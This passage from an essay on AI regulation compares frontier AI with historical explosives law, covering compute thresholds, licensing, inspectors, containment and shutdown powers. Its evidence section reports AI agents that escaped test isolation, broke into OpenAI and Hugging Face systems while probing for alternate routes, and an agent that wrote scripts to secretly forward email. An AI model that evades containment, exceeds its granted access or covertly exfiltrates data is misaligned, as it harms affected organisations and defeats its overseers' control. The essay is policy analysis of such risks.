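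Montana's right-to-compute law conflicts with the first premise as applied to computing, because it makes the state prove that each restriction is necessary. Anyone who concludes from Yick Wo's case that officials will always abuse such a power also rejects the first premise. People who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe reject the second. Someone who thinks a restriction would be unenforceable or cost too much can still accept both premises and the conclusion, because the conclusion is only that the state *may* act.

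The tradition let officials act on suspected dangers as well as known ones. They quarantined houses on suspicion of plague and killed horses that might have had glanders. They also closed New York's churchyards to prevent yellow fever, which graves do not cause, so a state that acts on suspicion may be wrong. These cases matter for AI because experts disagree about what future models will do, whereas everybody in 1784 knew what gunpowder did. A critic could therefore accept the first premise only for known dangers and the second only for suspected ones. "Danger" would then mean different things in the two premises, and the conclusion would not follow. But the tradition supports the first premise for suspected dangers too.

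### The evidence of danger

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, got round the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July. OpenAI described the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test.

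The harm was limited. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the agents exposed some private data, but that OpenAI said customer data and services were unaffected. Anthropic found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during security tests. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, by a manager at a security firm, points out that the year's escapes had different causes. Some models defeated their isolation, while in other cases the testers had told the model that it was in a simulation but had left a route to the internet open by mistake.

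On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts, and OpenAI was unsure why it had written them.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls the July events a significant loss of control and thinks something similar could easily happen in financial markets. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warned in September that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet. Amodei is well placed to know, but he sells the technology, and it is hard to say which way that biases him.

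By 2025, developers had also begun to report worrying test results. That May, Anthropic tightened its safeguards for one model because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI took a comparable precaution in July. Neither company claimed to have shown that its model could do this. Their tests had failed to establish that the models were safe, which is weaker than evidence that they were dangerous.

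Other experts, such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, doubt that catastrophe is likely. They regard AI as a normal technology whose effects will take decades to spread. They think ordinary security and safety engineering can control it, and that society should become more resilient instead of trying to keep people from getting powerful models. The July events count against some of their confidence in ordinary engineering, since OpenAI had engineers and controls. But the events also fit the view that companies will find such weaknesses through small accidents and repair them.

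People may also blame AI for things it did not do. In November, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. The homeland security secretary said on television that a contact believed superintelligence might be responsible, though he himself thought the outages were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK reports that the investigations pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. AI accidents will need investigators as good as Majendie, who showed the jury at the inquest on the *Tilbury* explosion that petroleum vapour went off before the gunpowder.

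The 2026 cases support the second premise well enough to justify requiring incident reports, outside inspection and stronger isolation for dangerous tests. They show that companies cannot always keep capable systems within the limits they set, and may take days to notice a failure. A ban on training needs more evidence, because nothing that happened in 2026 shows that a developer is about to build a model that could kill thousands of people.

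Barnett answers that the proof may come too late. Nobody can predict a model's abilities precisely before training it, or say how many untracked chips would be too many, so he wants governments to act early. Rodriguez, however, warns that a strong precautionary rule can block innovation and progress. Barnett's argument works best for measures that are cheap and reversible, such as tracking chips. If it also justified every expensive ban, a state could prohibit anything whose risks it did not understand.

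### A quantity limit that wears away

The closest thing to New York's 28-pound limit on gunpowder is a limit on training compute. The European Union applies extra duties above 10^25 operations, and California and New York use 10^26. Barnett would go further and have states forbid training above some threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concedes that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold sorts companies into two groups. The gunpowder limit also drew a sharp line through a risk that rose gradually with quantity.

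It helped regulators greatly that a pound of gunpowder was about as dangerous in 1830 as it had been in 1784. With AI, the compute needed for a given ability falls every year because developers keep finding better training methods and data.

Suppose that a model trained with 10^26 operations is dangerous and the law forbids any training run that large. If the compute needed for the same ability falls threefold a year, a developer can lawfully build an equally dangerous model with 3.3 × 10^25 operations after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two.

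The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023. Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined scores from 38 tests and estimated a sixfold fall each year, with a range from 1 to 50. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, probably between 2 and 50, but says that guess could easily change. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and got 16 or 60, depending on how it averaged the results.

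| Yearly fall in compute needed | Estimate | Operations needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2024 study | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, lower figure | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, higher figure | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

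To keep up, a regulator would have to cut the limit to a tenth of its previous level about every two years at the threefold rate, or about every seven months at the sixtyfold rate.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a figure of 3.22 a year, which is derived from the falling price of running a model of fixed ability, after allowing for cheaper hardware, and does not measure training directly. MIRI's figures describe how quickly developers catch up with an ability that some model already has, and they include improvements made after the main training run.

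This matters for a ban because followers can learn from the leader's model. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI gives an early example in which the small model kept 97 per cent of the larger one's abilities with 3 per cent of the compute. If a law stopped everyone from training the large model, nobody could distil it, so the limit might lose its effect more slowly than MIRI's figures imply. This is a guess, since no government has capped the largest models and all the data come from years when they kept growing.

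The averages may also overstate the benefit to small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that much of the measured improvement depends on the scale of training, because some methods save far more compute in a large run than in a small one. Epoch AI takes this finding seriously but notes that the experiments were small and the results were extrapolated to large models.

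A developer can also stay under a limit without discovering anything, much as London's gunpowder dealers did with their partitions. It can let a model work longer on each question, which *Beyond Training* (2026) treats as a substitute for training compute. It can also start from somebody else's finished model. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) usually takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute. California partly addresses this by adding the compute a developer later uses for fine-tuning to that of the original run, but counting training compute cannot identify a model that becomes dangerous because a user runs it for a week.

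*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends letting regulators lower thresholds quickly, as the European Commission already can without a new Act. This helps, but each cut brings in smaller developers. Even a fixed threshold covers more of them every year, because the largest training runs are growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Inspectors would therefore have to monitor more and more hardware, or monitor a great deal from the start, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Barnett thinks limits would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

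*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She is right that a fixed number is a poor way to decide which models are dangerous, but it is still useful for deciding which developers an inspector should visit first.

### How the law met nitroglycerine

Legislators faced a similar problem in the 1860s, when nitroglycerine, a far more powerful explosive, reached the market. Linda Hall Library's *The Use of Black Powder and Nitroglycerine on the Transcontinental Railroad* describes how, on 16 April 1866, representatives of the shipping company and Wells Fargo met at Wells Fargo's San Francisco office to settle who should pay for a crate's leak. The crate looked like thousands of others. An employee started to open it with a hammer and chisel, and the nitroglycerine inside exploded,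 killing about fifteen people.

Eleven weeks later, the U.S. Congress passed an act banning nitroglycerine in any amount, under all its trade names and in mixtures, from vehicles that carried passengers across state or national borders. Anyone sending it across a border by other means had to pack it in a metal vessel surrounded by plaster of Paris, or another material that would not explode when soaked with the oil, and label it "Nitro-Glycerine, Dangerous". Anyone who knowingly put it on a passenger vehicle faced at least two years in prison if it killed anybody. States and towns could still ban it altogether. The act created no inspectors and relied on informers, who got half the fines.

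In Britain, Hansard records that three members brought in a Bill in July 1869 to prohibit imports of nitroglycerine "for a limited period". The Act that Parliament passed that year required a licence to make, sell, carry or possess it. According to a notice in The London Gazette of 31 January 1873, a general licence covered anybody who gave his name, address and the location of his magazine, but only for three preparations, which the notice defined by recipe. Dynamite, for example, had to contain at least 25 per cent of an absorbent earth that stopped the nitroglycerine from seeping out. Anyone selling a different preparation needed a special licence, and the Home Secretary could add recipes to the approved list by publishing an order.

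The Explosives Act of 1875 kept this flexibility. According to the Irish Statute Book, ministers could set how much of each new explosive a person could keep for private use, instead of applying the fixed weight limit for gunpowder. They could also define an explosive's composition, and a substance that no longer matched the definition, even if only because it had deteriorated, did not count as that explosive.

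An AI law could borrow from this by using training compute to determine which developers had to notify the regulator, and tests of what a model can do to determine the restrictions. Models of an approved design could get a general licence, while a new design would need a special one. A developer who substantially altered an approved model would have to apply again, like a manufacturer who changed his recipe.

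A chemist could check the proportion of absorbent earth in a stick of dynamite, but nobody can determine a model's abilities from its ingredients, so examiners have to test the finished model. Barnett warns that standard tests often miss important abilities. Regulators also had more room for error with nitroglycerine, because they learned its danger from explosions that killed a few people at a time and used up the explosive.

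### Containment and location

The Explosives Act required powder magazines to be well away from the mills, so that one explosion would not set off another. Distance does not protect against a model that can reach other computers through the internet, so its developer has to isolate it. This is harder than storing gunpowder because AI agents can look for a way out. In the July incident, the agents kept trying other routes when one failed. A TechRadar article concludes that instructions to a model cannot make up for weaknesses in the systems around it.

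A law could require the equivalent of a steamboat's boiler test, with outside experts trying to break out of a test environment before a developer puts a dangerous model in it. The experts would need to be at least nearly as skilled as the model, and a model more skilled than they were might still find a way out that they had missed.

Location matters more for the chips. Barnett proposes gathering all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and requiring new chips to report their location in order to function. This is feasible now because a few factories make nearly all the best chips and relatively few data centres hold most of the computing power. It would fail if smugglers or governments hid enough chips, or if developers learned to train dangerous models across many small sites.

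These controls are better at preventing training than at preventing use. By Barnett's figures, a leading model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. Its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, may take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Stealing them can also be harder to notice than stealing barrels of gunpowder from a magazine, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place.

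### Licences and inspectors

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only developers who submit to oversight should be allowed to train potentially risky models, and that access to the newest chips could depend on joining the scheme. Barnett, with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in mind, suggests permanent inspectors inside the companies. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, explain that the commission licenses nuclear plants and keeps two inspectors on site. They think model development is the part of AI best suited to federal rules, because the market is national and the federal government is building expertise.

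An explosives licence limited the powder and workers allowed in each building. An AI licence could specify the largest permitted training run, the points at which the developer must stop and test the model, who may copy the weights, and how the developer must isolate risky tests. It should expire after a short time because changes made after approval may give a model new abilities, just as the *Sultana*'s boiler was patched shortly after the steamboat passed inspection.

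Licensing is the best of the old instruments for a danger that could be sudden and irreversible, because it applies before the harm occurs. It would also have some value if the catastrophic forecasts are wrong, because an inspector with access to OpenAI's network might have noticed the July intrusion before the 19th.

Governments would have to pay inspectors enough to attract people who work for the AI companies or might otherwise join them. They would also need a defensible reason for refusing a licence. If the tests do not measure danger, the decision rests on the inspector's opinion, and the applicant, like Yick Wo, is subject to an official's discretion. Until the tests improve, a regulator would do better to base most decisions on things it can check, such as security, isolation and honest reporting.

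### Shutting down and closing

An official who blew up a house in 1849 could see the fire, but one who must order an AI company to halt a training run or disconnect a model needs somebody to tell him that there is an emergency. In July that information came too late to stop the intrusion, so a shutdown power depends on continuous monitoring and immediate reports. Officials would also need to know beforehand which systems they can switch off safely, since a hospital might depend on the same service.

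The old conditions for an emergency order, imminent danger and no lesser remedy, would work quite well for AI. The order should also end unless a court confirms it within days. If the official turns out to have been wrong, the public should pay for the interruption, for the reasons Holmes gave in Miller v. Horton, where officials had a healthy horse killed.

A shutdown works while the developer controls the only copies, but does little once thousands of people have downloaded the weights. Barnett mentions research on extreme measures against an AI system that can spread by itself, including attempts to shut down the global internet, and notes that even these might fail. They would also do enormous damage, so having them as a last resort is no reason to postpone earlier precautions.

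Closure would mean banning a whole class of models. Moving slaughterhouses a few miles downriver was usually enough, because the smell stayed there. If one country closes its AI laboratories and the developers move to another, the first country may face the same danger with less control over it. A ban would also have to come before training, because a state cannot easily prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy of a finished model.

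Barnett's ban is therefore international. States would verify each other's compliance, restrict research that lets developers do more with less compute, and let people keep using existing models that were not catastrophically dangerous. Of all the instruments, this would offer the most protection if it worked, but it would also require the most from governments. The Bill of 1869 suggests a more modest, temporary ban, which would give regulators time to develop a licence and would expire unless they justified extending it. But a short ban would lose much of its value if researchers used the time to make training cheaper.

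### Where the comparison is weakest

Borders limit what a national law can do about AI, because a model trained in one country can help someone attack another, whereas a powder store in Brooklyn could not destroy a house in Boston. A national law can still reduce the danger if most of the leading developers and chips are within reach of a few governments, as they are now. Barnett also points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspection of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Compliance with an AI agreement would be harder to verify, because files are much harder to count than missiles.

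Model weights can be copied, which weakens every instrument that acts late. This also strengthens the case for acting early, because a government may never be able to undo the mistake of allowing a dangerous model, but it can lift an unnecessary restriction the following year.

Gunpowder had killed people for centuries before New York limited it, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. Reports of near misses can supply part of that record, as the explosives inspectors' reports did. But no number of small incidents can establish how likely a much larger and different one is. The law should not have to wait for the first disaster, so officials will have to act on uncertain estimates and should disclose the uncertainty.

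*Speech.* Limits on AI can raise free speech objections that limits on gunpowder did not. In 2000 a federal appeals court held, in a case about exporting encryption software, that the First Amendment protects source code, though it added that judges should also consider what the code can do. A limit on how many chips a company runs would probably survive, but Barnett's limits on research would be much harder to defend, especially if they stopped people from publishing. The government did persuade a judge in 1979 to stop a magazine from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but it dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. Secrets about training models would tend to get out in the same way.

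*Benefits.* New Yorkers lost very little when their powder had to stay in the magazine, but delaying AI could postpone medical treatments and cheaper services for many millions of people. If a year's delay cost $1 trillion in lost benefits and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the calculation shows why a cautious government should begin with measures that leave most uses alone. Inspecting a few large developers costs far less than a ban, so it can be worthwhile even if the risk is small.

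*Governments.* Parliament exempted the King's powder mills from the Act of 1772, and governments today want AI for their armed forces. A state that restricts private developers but builds the same models in a military data centre mostly moves the danger rather than reducing it. It could give inspectors with security clearances authority over its own projects, and the reactor regulator shows that a government can supervise an industry it also promotes. But a government is unlikely to accept such inspection if it expects its rivals to refuse. This difference has the weakest answer of the six, because the government would have to enforce a restriction that it is more tempted than anyone else to escape.

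### Who pays, and who gets to stay

If an American government ordered a developer to stop training a model, it would probably not owe the developer compensation. The developer would keep its chips and could rent them out or use them for safer models, so it could not claim a total loss as David Lucas did. The *Penn Central* considerations also usually favour the government. The developer would have a better claim if the government took the chips or the weights for its own use. It might also have a better claim if officials published its methods after promising to keep them secret, since the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause.

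Fairness supports a similar answer. While Hadacheck could say that his brickyard was harmless when he bought the land, the leading AI companies cannot easily claim that the danger was unforeseeable, because their executives have warned about it for years. But if a company follows every condition of its licence and officials revoke it because they changed their minds, the company has a fair claim to part of its costs, much like Massachusetts's oldest mill owners.

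Restrictions can also benefit the companies they restrict. A pause on training larger models would leave today's leading companies with the most capable models and bar anyone from overtaking them. Like New York's failed ban on hay presses, the nitroglycerine notice of 1873 favoured established firms. The notice confirmed every existing licence to manufacture the explosive but made people who stored or sold it apply again.

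The general licence is a better model, because anybody who met the published conditions could get one. An AI regulator could likewise refuse to cap the number of licences, make existing developers renew theirs on the same terms as newcomers, and charge fees in proportion to revenue. It could exempt small projects until they approached a dangerous size. If safety required leaving a capability with one or two companies, the law could make them serve other businesses at a regulated price, as Louisiana made the Crescent City company serve the butchers.
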